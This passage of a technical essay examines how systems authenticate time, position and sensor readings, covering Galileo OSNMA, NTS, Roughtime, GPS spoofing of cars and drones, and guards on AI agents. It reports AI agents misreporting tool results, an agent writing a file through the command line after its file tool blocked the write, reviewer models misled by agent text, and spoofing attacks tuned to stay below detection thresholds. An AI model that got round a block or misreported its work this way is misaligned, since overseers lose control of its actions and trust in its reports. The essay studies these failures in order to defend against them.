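Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service is meant to authenticate the distances that receivers measure, too. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, the satellites will encrypt the code used for these measurements on one of their frequencies. Users will download short stretches of this code, encrypted with OSNMA keys that are still secret. A receiver can presumably record the signal, wait for the key to be released, then decrypt the code and look for it in the recording.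 Internal tests began on 3 December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt the signal on nearly all the satellites during 2026. Someone could still record the encrypted signal and rebroadcast it late.

OSNMA is already in use. Its first application is the smart tachograph, a device that records a truck or bus driver's time at the wheel and where the vehicle has been. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Manufacturers have also built OSNMA into timing receivers and into a chip for wearables and asset trackers, and Romania requires it on new patrol vessels.

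The tachograph is a demanding application because the people with most reason to falsify its record, the driver and the haulier, have physical access to it. OSNMA can't stop them from interfering with the receiver or its antenna. The guidelines recommend physical protection against tampering and comparison with other sensors, such as a wheel-based distance counter. The service definition limits OSNMA to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems supplement it.

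### Signed time over the internet

Network Time Security (NTS) adds authentication to the Network Time Protocol. Cloudflare's *Network Time Security* describes its two phases. A computer first agrees on secret keys with a server over the same kind of encrypted connection that protects websites. The computer and server then exchange ordinary time messages with codes made from those keys. An attacker on the network can no longer forge or alter replies, and each reply must match a specific request, so the attacker can't reuse old replies either.

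The attacker can still delay a reply, and a delay in one direction makes the clock wrong by half that delay. Nasrullah and Anwar cite a proof that a two-way protocol can rule out such delays only if messages take the shortest possible route, which the internet doesn't guarantee. Without that guarantee, the client can't tell whether a message took a longer route or was held up on a shorter one.

NTS also doesn't show that the server's time is right. A server with the wrong time sends that time in authenticated messages, and a malicious volunteer in a pool would do the same. RDEM Systems' *Must NTS be proven end to end?* (2026) points out that the server gets its time from another source, and that the company's measurements couldn't establish how well that link is protected. The company, which runs NTS servers, also found ten servers that advertise the protection but don't deliver it.

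Few time servers offer NTS. Among the large providers, Huppert and colleagues name only Cloudflare as deploying it. RDEM Systems' *Time servers in Europe* counts 217 NTS servers among 3,162 European time sources as of 25 October 2026, or about 7 per cent, and finds none in 18 of 40 countries. Ubuntu's switch to authenticated time will probably increase use. Germany's national metrology institute will probably increase it too, because it is replacing a paid authenticated service with free NTS, according to RDEM Systems' *NTS Enabled Across Our Entire Pool Secured*. Venhoek's *NTS extensions for enabling pools* (2026) describes a way for a group of servers to divide NTS users among themselves.

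A computer without even an approximate time has trouble starting Network Time Security (NTS), because it can't check the dates on the server's certificate.

### Catching a time server in a contradiction

Roughtime is a protocol designed partly for this problem. A computer sends a nonce to a server, which returns a signed reply with a time and a margin of error, typically a few seconds (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026, *Roughtime*). The reply shows that the server signed that time after receiving the request. The specification states that a valid reply doesn't prove the time is correct.

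What Roughtime adds is a way to prove that some server was wrong. The computer queries at least three servers, one after another, and goes through the sequence twice. Each nonce after the first is calculated from the previous reply, which proves the order of the replies. For any two of them, it must be true that

earlier reply's time − its margin ≤ later reply's time + its margin

Suppose server A gives 12:00:00 and server B, which is ten minutes fast, then gives 12:10:00, both with margins of three seconds. These replies are consistent, since ten minutes might have passed between them. In the second round, A gives 12:00:01. B's earlier reply put the time at 12:09:57 or later, and A's new reply puts it at 12:00:04 or earlier, so they can't both be right. The computer can publish the replies, which prove that at least one server gave a false time, but not which one. The specification leaves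 it to others to investigate and remove the culprit. If all the servers give the same false time, their replies don't contradict each other.

Delay does limited harm. If someone holds back a reply for 20 seconds, the computer may take a time that is 20 seconds old to be current, so under the protocol it should reject replies that take longer than a limit the programmer chooses. Delays also can't make an honest server look dishonest, because the comparison depends on the order of the replies and not on how long they took. The specification recommends that servers occasionally send a wrong time with an invalid signature, to expose computers that don't check signatures.

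A margin of a few seconds is too coarse for ordering financial trades, but it would meet OSNMA's 15-second requirement and is good enough to check a certificate, after which NTS can supply a more precise time.

The Internet Engineering Steering Group approved Roughtime as an experimental standard in March 2026, and its announcement mentions several existing implementations. In *Document Action*, an email forwarding the decision, Ira (2026) describes Roughtime as already widely deployed in cloud and content-delivery networks. Public use is less evident. The server operators' forum, *proto-roughtime*, lists only 47 conversations, and in one, someone asks for an up-to-date list of servers.

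### Clocks inside protected hardware

Authenticating a time signal is little use if an intruder can change the computer's clock after the signal arrives. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the operating system can't read or alter, and several research systems keep a clock there.

Nasrullah and Anwar consider these designs flawed. A program that needs the trusted time has to run inside the protected area, next to encryption keys and other secrets. If many programs need the time, some untrustworthy code will probably end up there too. The designs also lack a secure way to set the clock from outside. In some processors, such as those with Intel's SGX, messages from a time server reach the protected area through the ordinary operating system, which can delay them even if it can't read them. Other designs, such as ARM's TrustZone, give the protected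 area its own counter, but the software there has bugs. For two such systems, Nasrullah and Anwar list 72 known vulnerabilities between 2018 and 2023, 24 of them critical.

Their alternative keeps the programs out of the protected area and makes the clock available to all of them. It needs a counter that runs at a fixed frequency and that no software can change. A separate processor, beyond the operating system's reach, synchronises with the outside world and publishes a correction that programs can read but not alter. Each program then works out the time for itself:

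time = correction + count ÷ frequency

This proposal seems sensible, but Nasrullah and Anwar haven't built it. It would stop an intruder from resetting the clock for every program at once. An intruder who controls the operating system could still interfere with a program while it does the calculation, and someone with physical access could heat the crystal. The separate processor would be as vulnerable to delayed messages as any other computer. Very precise clocks can help attackers extract secrets from other programs, so Nasrullah and Anwar want the machine's firmware to control how finely each program can read the counter.

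### Receipts for an AI agent's tool calls

An AI agent can misreport a reading that reached it intact. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, March 2026) proposes signed receipts to catch this. When the language model requests a tool call, the harness runs it and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The receipt also includes the number of results and key facts such as names and prices. The model never has the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. Before the user sees the answer, a checker compares the model's claims with the receipts.

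Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages. Of these, 1,200 each contained one of six types of error, such as an invented tool call or a wrong count of results. The checker caught 94.2 per cent of invented tool calls, 91.3 per cent of false claims that a search had found nothing, 87.6 per cent of wrong counts and 78.4 per cent of invented sources. It wrongly flagged 4 per cent of correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The best rival method, a trained classifier, caught 68 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correct answers.

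Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91 per cent, which doesn't fit the results for each error. The six errors were equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of their individual rates, which is 87 per cent. The scenarios were also artificial, and part of the method relies on the model to label its own inferences honestly.

A more basic weakness is that the same key makes and checks the receipts, as with Galileo's tags, so they prove little to an outsider who doesn't trust the operator of the harness. The published formula for the signature also leaves out the number of results and the key facts, although the paper's text describes the number as protected. Someone with access to the stored receipts might be able to change these entries, but not the fingerprint of the full output, without invalidating the signature.

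Receipts also can't expose a tool that returns false data. In Li and colleagues' experiment with the forged time, the harness would have issued a valid receipt for every false result, and the agents reported those results faithfully. Basu acknowledges this limit. Answers with the highest rating, "Fully Verified", were correct 98.7 per cent of the time, and most of the remaining errors came from the tools. But the scenarios contained few such errors, so that figure doesn't show how often the rating would be right when someone is tampering with a tool. Users might also take "Fully Verified" to mean that the answer is true.

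### What a fast reply proves about distance

Delay undermines most of the methods above, but it is the basis of *distance bounding*, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in 1993. A verifier sends an unpredictable challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after a challenge is sent puts the responder within about 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. The responder can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it can seem nearer only by replying before the challenge arrives. Brands and Chaum prevent early replies by using many rapid one-bit challenges. A responder that replies early has to guess, with an even chance of being right each time, so it passes 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts. The responder signs a record of the exchange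 afterwards, so the slow signature calculation doesn't affect the timing.

The verifier needs to measure a short interval accurately, but it doesn't need to know the date. A constant error in its clock cancels out, as it does for waiting periods.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed in 2024 that AI chips could use a similar method to show where they are. The aim is to detect chips smuggled to countries covered by American export controls. Trusted servers at known locations would send challenges, and each chip would answer with a key stored inside it. A satellite receiver would be less reliable, because a smuggler who holds the chip could send the receiver a forged signal.

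One objection is that slow, indirect internet connections can make an honest chip seem much farther away than it is. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a chip is 300 kilometres from a server but the cable between them is 600 kilometres long, the round trip takes at least six milliseconds, which proves only that the chip is within 900 kilometres. That may be enough to show that the chip is on the right continent, but not that it is on the near side of a border 150 kilometres from the server, which would take a reply within one millisecond. Supporters can answer that the check only has to rule out certain countries, that more servers would tighten the limit, and that the check can use the fastest of many replies. These answers work less well for a data centre close to a border.

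A smuggler might also extract a chip's key and leave a small device near the server to answer in the chip's place. The method is therefore only as secure as the chip's protection of its key. But extracting keys from thousands of chips would probably be expensive, so the check could still discourage large-scale smuggling.

Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, argued in August 2025 that building back doors and kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. This is a stronger argument against remote shutdown than against location checks, because a chip can answer a challenge without giving anyone control over it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. However, a location check reveals roughly where a customer's chips are, and the software that answers it could have security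 flaws.

Even with a perfect check, a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is in a forbidden country. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply at all, so someone has to decide how to treat a missing reply. The check also locates only the chip, whose user may be renting it from another continent.

### A heated thermometer with a valid signature

Suppose the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport had signed its suspect readings. Checking the signatures would have revealed any change made to the figures between the station and the weather service. But if someone had warmed the air around the thermometer, as the drop in humidity suggests, the station would have measured that air and signed the result. The reading would have come from the right instrument, unaltered and on time, but would still have been wrong about the weather in Paris.

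Valid signatures would have helped the investigators by ruling out tampering in transit. But an agent told to pay insurance claims when the temperature exceeded 20°C could have checked every signature and still paid wrongly.

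## Can independent sources expose or outvote a false one?

A second thermometer, unlike a signature, could have exposed the false reading in Paris. If two thermometers disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. With three or more, a system can go by the majority, so one false reading no longer decides the outcome.

Suppose five thermometers read 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, 25.0 and 25.0°C, and both readings of 25.0 are false. The mean is 22.06, about two degrees too high. The median, the middle reading when sorted by size, is 20.2. If the tamperer also replaces the true reading of 20.2 with 25.0, the median rises to 25.0.

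A single false reading can move a mean as far as the tamperer likes, but a median stays between the lowest and highest true readings as long as most readings are true. The tamperer can still move the median within that range. If the three true readings were 19.0, 19.8 and 20.1°C, two false high ones would raise the median from 19.8 to 20.1°C, which is enough to trigger an insurance policy that pays above 20°C. A median therefore protects a threshold well only when the true readings are close together.

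### How many false sources are too many?

A similar limit applies when the sensors measure different things. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) consider a linear, noise-free system with p sensors. An attacker controls the same q sensors throughout and can change their readings by any amount. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if q is half of p or more, no method can always recover the system's true state, even when it uses full knowledge of how the system behaves.

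Two explanations can fit the same readings equally well. If two of four sensors indicate that a tank is full and the other two indicate that it is half full, either pair could be false, and no calculation from the readings alone can settle which. Knowing in advance that some states are impossible may break the tie, and so may a sensor that the attacker certainly can't reach.

Even when fewer than half the sensors are falsified, it isn't always possible to recover a system's true state. If q of p sensors are falsified, recovery is possible exactly when, for any two different states, more than 2q sensors give different readings at some point. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, meet this condition whenever q is less than half of p, but practical systems can be exceptions.

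Suppose a vehicle has a GPS receiver, a wheel sensor, an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a compass. Five sensors could outvote two false ones if they all measured position, but only the GPS receiver does. If the vehicle were 100 metres further east, with the same speed and heading, the other four readings would be the same. Those four sensors therefore can't correct a false GPS position by themselves. They can track the vehicle's movement from a trusted starting point, but their errors build up as it travels.

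Clocks that have to agree with one another face a stricter limit. Danny Dolev, Joseph Halpern and Raymond Strong proved in 1984 that, without signatures, a group of clocks can stay synchronised only if fewer than a third of them are faulty, so tolerating one faulty clock takes at least four clocks. The proof assumes that a faulty clock can report different times to different clocks.

Suppose clock A reads 12:01, clock B reads 12:02, and a faulty clock C reports 12:00 to A and 12:03 to B. If each clock adopts the median of the three times it has, A keeps 12:01 and B keeps 12:02. C can repeat this as A and B drift further apart. If there is also a fourth clock, D, which reads 12:01:30, and every clock drops the highest and lowest times and averages the other two, A moves to 12:01:15 and B to 12:01:45. The gap between them halves.

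Signatures relax the limit, because A and B could forward C's signed messages to each other and discover the contradiction. The limit also doesn't apply to a computer that only reads the time from several servers. It doesn't have to agree with other computers, so it needs only a majority of correct servers. The stricter limit matters for systems such as a group of trading agents that must all stop at the same moment.

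### How sensor fusion weights its sources

Vehicles rarely take a simple vote, because their sensors differ in accuracy and in what they measure. They usually combine the readings with a *Kalman filter*, which repeatedly predicts the vehicle's position from its last position and its motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + w × (measurement − prediction)

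w = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the uncertainty of the measurement, both expressed as variances (the square of the typical error). The filter gives the measurement more weight when the prediction is less certain. Most filters also ignore outliers, measurements implausibly far from the prediction.

If the typical error is 10 centimetres for the prediction and 30 for the measurement, w is 0.1. A common outlier test would reject a measurement more than about 62 centimetres from the prediction, so one false measurement can move the estimate by at most about 6 centimetres. If the prediction's typical error grows to 30 centimetres, w rises to 0.5 and the cut-off to about 83 centimetres, so a false measurement can move the estimate by up to about 42 centimetres. Greater uncertainty in the prediction gives a false measurement more weight and makes the filter less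 likely to reject it.

### When the false source takes over

Many researchers believed that sensor fusion would defeat GPS spoofing in self-driving cars, because no single sensor determines the result. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this belief on the fusion software of Baidu Apollo, which runs robotaxis in China. The software finds the car's position by combining GPS, motion sensors and lidar scans matched to a detailed map. Its normal error is about 5 centimetres.

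At first the results supported the belief. The researchers divided a recording of a real drive into ten-second windows and searched for the false GPS positions that would do the most damage in each. In 76 per cent of the windows, even these could not shift the estimated position by the 0.9 metres needed to put a car off a local road. In artificial data without sensor noise, no shift exceeded 8 centimetres. The lidar corrected the estimate five times between GPS readings, so the errors had little chance to build up.

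In 14 per cent of the windows, however, the error grew exponentially and passed two metres. These were mostly periods when the lidar's position, the filter's own estimate or both were unusually uncertain. The false GPS readings had a normal stated accuracy, so the filter gave them more weight. Once they had pulled the estimate far enough, the filter rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers, because an outlier test compares each measurement with the current estimate.

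Shen and colleagues then designed an attack that exploits such periods. They tested it on six recordings of real drives, starting from every possible point and allowing each attempt up to two minutes. With the best settings for each recording, at least 97 per cent of attempts would have put the car off the road, and at least 91.3 per cent would have put it in the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average.

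These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's likely success, because the best settings differed between recordings. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings using other recordings, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 per cent. On the one recording where the researchers tried random false positions, these succeeded in only 3.7 and 0.2 per cent of attempts, so fusion does defeat crude spoofing.

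The researchers inserted false positions into recorded data and ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a barrier or a sign. They did not forge a radio signal or endanger a real car. A real attacker would have to follow the car closely and measure its position very accurately, which the researchers assumed was possible but did not test. Apollo's was the only commercial-grade fusion software they could obtain, so other companies' cars may be more or less vulnerable.

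### Checking the position against the lane

One defence suggested in *Drift with Devil* was a camera that detects lane markings. If the filter places a car half a metre left of the lane's centre and the camera shows it half a metre right, one of them must be wrong. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) built this check in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. They first verified that the lidar positions hardly depended on lane markings, so the camera supplied new information.

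The check caught all 562 attacks on recorded drives without a false alarm. The researchers had chosen its alarm threshold using the same recordings, so the perfect score is less impressive. But the check also made no errors on a separate night-time drive, with 98 attacked stretches of road and 98 normal ones.

Detection alone did not keep the car in its lane. On one motorway recording, a car that braked as soon as the alarm sounded but kept steering by the false position would still have strayed as far as the attacker wanted in more than 75 per cent of the attacks. The full defence combines the camera and the filter while the car stops, giving less weight to whichever shows the larger deviation from the lane's centre. With this defence, the car stopped within its lane every time. The researchers also tested the response on a car-sized vehicle in a car park, at up to 4 metres per second. That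 test used lane positions from a map instead of camera images, so it was a better test of the steering than of lane detection.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to stay just below its threshold. Shen, Luo and colleagues calculate that this attacker could shift the car by 0.7 metres, or by up to 1.29 metres with perfect timing and a large camera error. They consider this safe because their threshold for a successful attack on a local road was 1.3 metres. The worst case is only one centimetre below that, and *Drift with Devil*, which assumed narrower lanes, counted a shift of 0.9 metres as enough to leave the road.

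The check also needs lane markings, which are missing at many junctions. Only 15 of 1,813 attacks in the recordings reached their goal in such places, and the attacker couldn't choose where that happened. More fundamentally, the camera shows where the car is within a lane, but not which road it is on. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false route can evade fusion filters if it matches the car's real movements and the road network. A car in the middle of its lane on the wrong street would presumably pass the lane check too.

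### Is spoofing easier to detect on a drone?

Han and Kim's recent drone paper, *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, by contrast, calls GPS spoofing "trivially detectable" by modern sensor fusion and built-in safety mechanisms. It cites earlier work for this claim and does not test it.

Much of the disagreement comes from how large an error must be to matter. An error of half a metre can take a car out of its lane, whereas the drone attacks in earlier detection research aimed for about 50 metres. A common defence for drones predicts the vehicle's movement from its control commands and compares the prediction with GPS. When Shen, Luo and colleagues adapted this method to cars, it did only slightly better than guessing. On a winding road, the predicted position was wrong by more than a metre within one second, so ordinary prediction errors were larger than the attack the method had to detect. Tyre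 friction, sloping roads and high speeds make a car's movement hard to predict that precisely.

Detection also depends on how fast the attacker shifts the signal. A sudden jump of 50 metres contradicts the motion sensors at once, but a slow drift may never clearly contradict them. *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks* (2021), a survey of attacks that send drones off course, concludes that drones' Kalman filters detect only very large falsifications. In Park and Yoo's simulations (*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, 2026), the autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm while false GPS positions drifted by 2 to 20 centimetres per second. At the upper rate, the error reaches 12 metres in a minute.

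A separate monitor compared GPS with the filter's predictions over the whole flight and detected the drift in all 20 runs at each speed. It also raised one false alarm in ten flights without an attack, too few flights to give a reliable rate. So a drone's sensors may provide enough information to detect slow spoofing even when its standard software doesn't use it. The description "trivially detectable" seems fair for sudden jumps but not for slow attacks on the standard autopilot.

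All these checks depend on accurate readings from the motion sensors, but researchers have shown that outsiders can falsify those readings too. Han and Kim study false gyroscope readings. A drone can compare its accelerometer with GPS fairly directly, since both provide information about its velocity, but no other sensor on it measures rotation. The filter has to infer a gyroscope error from the drift it eventually causes, and by then the drone has already moved. Fusion fails here because too few sensors respond to the falsified quantity, as Fawzi and colleagues' condition predicts.

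### Detecting spoofing from movement alone

A team at East Texas A&M University has tried to detect spoofed flights without using any GPS data. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the team's models use how fast the drone moves, in what direction and for how long. The team had records of 96 real flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing attacks. Some attacks supplied a single false location, and others supplied coordinates that changed over time. The team kept back 22 complete flights for testing, which prevents a model from doing well merely by recognising a flight from its training data.

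The team compared eight models. The best had already learned from large collections of other time-series data, and the team then trained a small added part to label short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal. Using only ten consecutive readings, a model called Chronos scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches it caught with the share of its alarms that were right.

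Harrison gives no separate false-alarm rate, and the score alone doesn't determine one. If half the test stretches were abnormal and the two proportions were equal, the model would raise a false alarm on 2.5 per cent of normal stretches. A drone that ran the check every second would then have a false alarm about every 40 seconds. An earlier thesis from the same group, Shin's *Trajectory-Driven Intelligent System for UAV Location Integrity Checks*, reports a performance of up to 98.9 per cent, with false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of normal cases. At one check per second, even a 1 per cent rate would mean a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

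The method has an advantage because a forger can't directly change the data that the detector gets from the motion sensors, and can only influence how the drone moves. Presumably the models learned how a drone reacts to a false position, so a slow drift that causes only gentle corrections would be much harder for them to detect. The team has so far tested the method on recorded flights and next plans to run the check during a flight.

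Detection delay matters because a car can leave its lane in half a minute, but there is little evidence on how quickly detectors react to gradual spoofing on roads. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured the delay on a real driving sequence that contained only two attacks, and describes the result as illustrative.

### Many sources, one cause

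Adding sources helps much less if one event can falsify several of them at once, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*. If three sources are each false 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, at least two are false together only 0.03 per cent of the time. If a shared cause also falsifies all three 0.1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.13 per cent of the time. With five sources, independent failures almost never produce a false majority, but the majority is still wrong about 0.10 per cent of the time because the shared cause can falsify all five.

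Even this calculation is too optimistic against a deliberate tamperer, who will look for the shared cause. Combining prices from several exchanges, for example, apparently didn't stop traders from changing the result of Polymarket's bitcoin contracts.

Park and Yoo give a particularly clear example. Drones in a swarm can guard against spoofing by comparing their GPS positions with radio measurements of the distances between them. If one drone reports a false position, its distances no longer fit. But suppose a forger shifts every position by the same amount b. For two drones at positions x₁ and x₂, the difference between the reported positions is

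(x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂

The shift cancels out, so every distance still fits, however many drones there are. In simulation, one such detector raised the alarm for only 1.7 per cent of these shifts, even though its designers had accepted a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A hundred drones that share a false GPS signal supply a hundred readings, but no independent evidence of where the swarm is. (Forging an identical shift for a large swarm would be difficult in practice, and an imperfect one would distort the distances.)

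Park and Yoo propose giving some drones an *anchor*, a source of position that doesn't use GPS, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. One anchor is enough to reveal a common shift, but revealing a rotation as well takes at least two. The swarm then uses the measured distances to work out where the other drones are. In simulation, when false GPS signals had shifted the swarm by about 10 metres, this method located the drones that had no anchor with a median error of 0.39 metres.

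Anchors also limit what the swarm can detect, because their own readings may drift. Let γ be the fastest drift expected of an anchor, T the length of the flight and s the time when the attack starts. The detector has to tolerate a discrepancy of γT, or it would raise false alarms on honest flights. In the worst case, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the attack and hides another γT. An attack that shifts the swarm at speed v is therefore detectable only if v(T − s) exceeds 2γT, or

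v > 2γ ÷ (1 − s/T)

If the attack starts a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit is 2.67γ. The simulations gave 2.66γ plus 1.3 centimetres per second, with the extra probably due to noise. If anchors can drift at 1 centimetre per second, an attack of just under 4 centimetres per second would go unnoticed and move the swarm more than 2 metres a minute.

Adding anchors does not help much if they fail together. In one of Park and Yoo's tests, a 10 per cent rate of shared anchor failure cut the detection rate from 100 to 17 per cent. Cameras that all rely on the same outdated map, for instance, could make the same mistake. Combining different kinds of anchor, such as cameras and radio beacons, makes it less likely that a single cause will make them all fail.

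Sometimes the shared cause of false readings can be detected. Real satellite signals arrive from many directions and from thousands of kilometres away, but a forger may send all the false ones from a single nearby transmitter. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for the small differences this creates between the raw measurements of different drones. In simulation, a measure of how detectable these differences were fell with the square of the distance to the transmitter, and was about 123 times larger for a 300-metre swarm than for a 90-metre one. A compact swarm far from the transmitter would thus have little evidence of the forgery.

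A single receiver can make a mistake similar to the swarm's. A long-established check called RAIM calculates the receiver's position from different groups of satellites and looks for disagreement. It can expose one faulty satellite, but not the deception described in the first section, in which a forger replaces every signal. Later versions added outside sources such as wireless networks, usually on the assumption that nobody had tampered with them. *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) instead treats every source as possibly false.

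Sources can also lose their independence over time, as when a business jet's backup unit accepts the same false position as its GPS receiver. An AI agent that finds the same price on three websites may have found three copies of one feed. To judge how many independent sources a system has, a designer can ask which readings would stay correct if a particular signal, supplier or piece of software were false. The answer may differ for each one.

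*Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) describes another link between sources that look separate. A phone combines satellite positions with estimates from nearby Wi-Fi and mobile networks. In a controlled demonstration with forged satellite signals, apps received a location near the false one even though the network estimate disagreed. The network estimate comes from a database that location companies build partly from positions that phones send them. If a spoofed phone shares its location, the false position can enter that database, and the Wi-Fi estimate may later support the forged signal instead of contradicting it.

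## How can an objective be built to withstand a false reading?

Signatures and independent sources stop many false readings, but some will still get through. The harm a false reading does depends on what the system is allowed to do in response, and the designer can limit that in advance.

### A check outside the model

A *reference monitor* is software that examines every action a program attempts and blocks those that break a rule. James Anderson set out three requirements for it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The program must not be able to bypass or alter the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

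Li and colleagues point out that a rule in a language model's instructions, such as "do not deploy during the change freeze", meets none of these requirements. The model may ignore the rule, or text in a file or a tool's reply may override it. Nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond to the rule.

Models can also break a simple rule when nobody is attacking them. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave five open models a three-line rule for turning an estimate of an engine's remaining life into a maintenance decision. The models' first answers broke the rule in 41 to 65 per cent of ordinary cases, mostly by recommending an inspection when the rule required either immediate maintenance or none. These were small models, and leading ones would probably do better, but a few lines of code would apply the rule correctly every time.

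An external check works only if it covers every route to the action. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the agent's workspace, but its command line did not. The model wrote the file through the command line in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a second language model to review actions. Both blocked the action whenever the reviewer failed to give a usable reply, which is the safer default. But the reviewer reads text that the agent controls, so whatever misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too.

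*Tether* (2026) addresses the verification requirement for agents that work through a command line. It formally proves properties of the monitor's rules and compiles those rules directly into the running monitor. A separate component infers what each command will do, and a wrong inference could presumably still let a forbidden action through.

### Permissions that depend on the time

Li and colleagues recommend that the harness supply the time and enforce any rule that depends on it. For a change freeze, the harness would store the end date where the agent can't edit it. When the agent tried to deploy, the harness would check its own clock and allow or block the deployment. A forged time from a tool, which the agents accepted in every test, might still lead the agent to try too early, but the attempt would fail.

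When the harness checks permissions also matters. If it checks only when a job starts, a job that begins ten minutes before a permission expires can continue for hours afterwards. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore favours checking at each access. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes building an expiry time into every permission. An agent that passes a permission to another agent can't extend it, and the system deletes expired permissions instead of marking them as expired. Deletion also prevents anyone from reviving an expired permission by setting the clock back later.

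A limit on how many times a permission can be used doesn't depend on a clock. Suppose an agent takes two actions a second under a permission that lasts ten minutes. If someone withdraws the permission just after it starts but the agent's copy stays valid until it expires, the agent could take about 1,200 unauthorised actions. With a limit of 50 uses, it could take at most 50, however wrong the clock is. Neither limit detects whether the permission still serves its purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permission may still be valid after the task is complete, and that asking people too often to renew permissions leads to fatigue.

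This arrangement doesn't depend on the model's estimate of the time, but it still depends on the crystal in the harness's computer, the operating system, the source that corrects the clock, and everyone who can edit the stored end date. Nasrullah and Anwar describe how an intruder who controlled a self-driving car's system software could give each sensor a different time. A similar intruder could presumably show the harness a false time while other programs display the correct one. The end date also needs protection, because all three agents that Li and colleagues tested could edit their own settings files in their most permissive mode.

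### How much should one reading count?

A rule that permits deployment whenever the clock shows that the freeze is over assumes the clock is right. The harness could instead treat the reading as evidence that makes it more likely, but not certain, that the freeze has ended.

Suppose that, before anyone looks at the clock, there is a 5 per cent chance that the freeze is over. There is a 1 per cent chance that someone has tampered with the clock, and a tampered clock always gives the reading "over". An honest clock gives the wrong answer once in 1,000 readings. The chance of reading "over" is then

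if the freeze is over: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.99901

if it is not over: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

Bayes' rule combines these with the starting chance of 5 per cent:

(0.05 × 0.99901) ÷ (0.05 × 0.99901 + 0.95 × 0.01099) ≈ 0.83

After one "over" reading, there is still a 17 per cent chance that the freeze is in force. More than nine tenths of that doubt comes from possible tampering, so a more accurate clock would hardly reduce it.

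A second "over" reading from an independent clock raises the chance that the freeze is over to about 99.8 per cent, because two separate acts of tampering are very unlikely. But if one act would falsify both clocks, the chance of two "over" readings during the freeze is still slightly more than 1 per cent. The second reading then raises the chance that the freeze is over from 83 to only 84 per cent, because it nearly rules out an honest error, which was already rare.

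Whether 83 per cent is enough depends on the stakes. If deploying during the freeze would do 100 times as much harm as deploying on time would do good, the chance of deploying on time has to exceed 100 ÷ 101, or about 99 per cent. Two independent clocks reach that threshold, but one clock or two clocks with a shared weakness do not.

A reading of "not over" deserves much more trust. Nobody fakes that reading in this example, so after seeing it once, the chance that the freeze has ended is only about 1 in 19,000. A designer can therefore require more evidence for the reading that a tamperer would want.

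The accuracy of the answer depends on the estimates behind it. If the chance of tampering were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, there would be a 34 per cent chance that the freeze had ended after a single "over" reading.

### Checking a reading against the past

The starting probability can come from the system's own history. For example, if a local crystal oscillator has counted one hour, that is strong evidence against a clock that has jumped ahead by two days. Arunkumar and colleagues built a monitor on this principle for agents that schedule engine maintenance. The agents rely on software that uses sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles an engine has left. Between repairs, that number shouldn't rise, and it should fall by no more than one for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor projects the last 30 accepted estimates forward and sends the decision to a person if a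 new estimate breaks these limits by more than a set margin.

The researchers tested the monitor on NASA's simulated records of 100 engines, against an attacker who knows the limits and gets one attempt. When the monitor checked only that the estimate fell in a plausible range, the attacker could make a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance in 52.9 per cent of cases and hide an approaching failure in 15.1 per cent. The check against history reduced these figures to 4.6 per cent and zero. It also referred 2.7 per cent of genuine readings to a person.

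A monitor that checked only where data came from and which tools the agent could use gave no protection against false sensor readings. One attack that used them succeeded 54 per cent of the time with or without the monitor, compared with 12 per cent under the full ConfGuard system. The request to the maintenance tool was properly authorised, and only its content was wrong.

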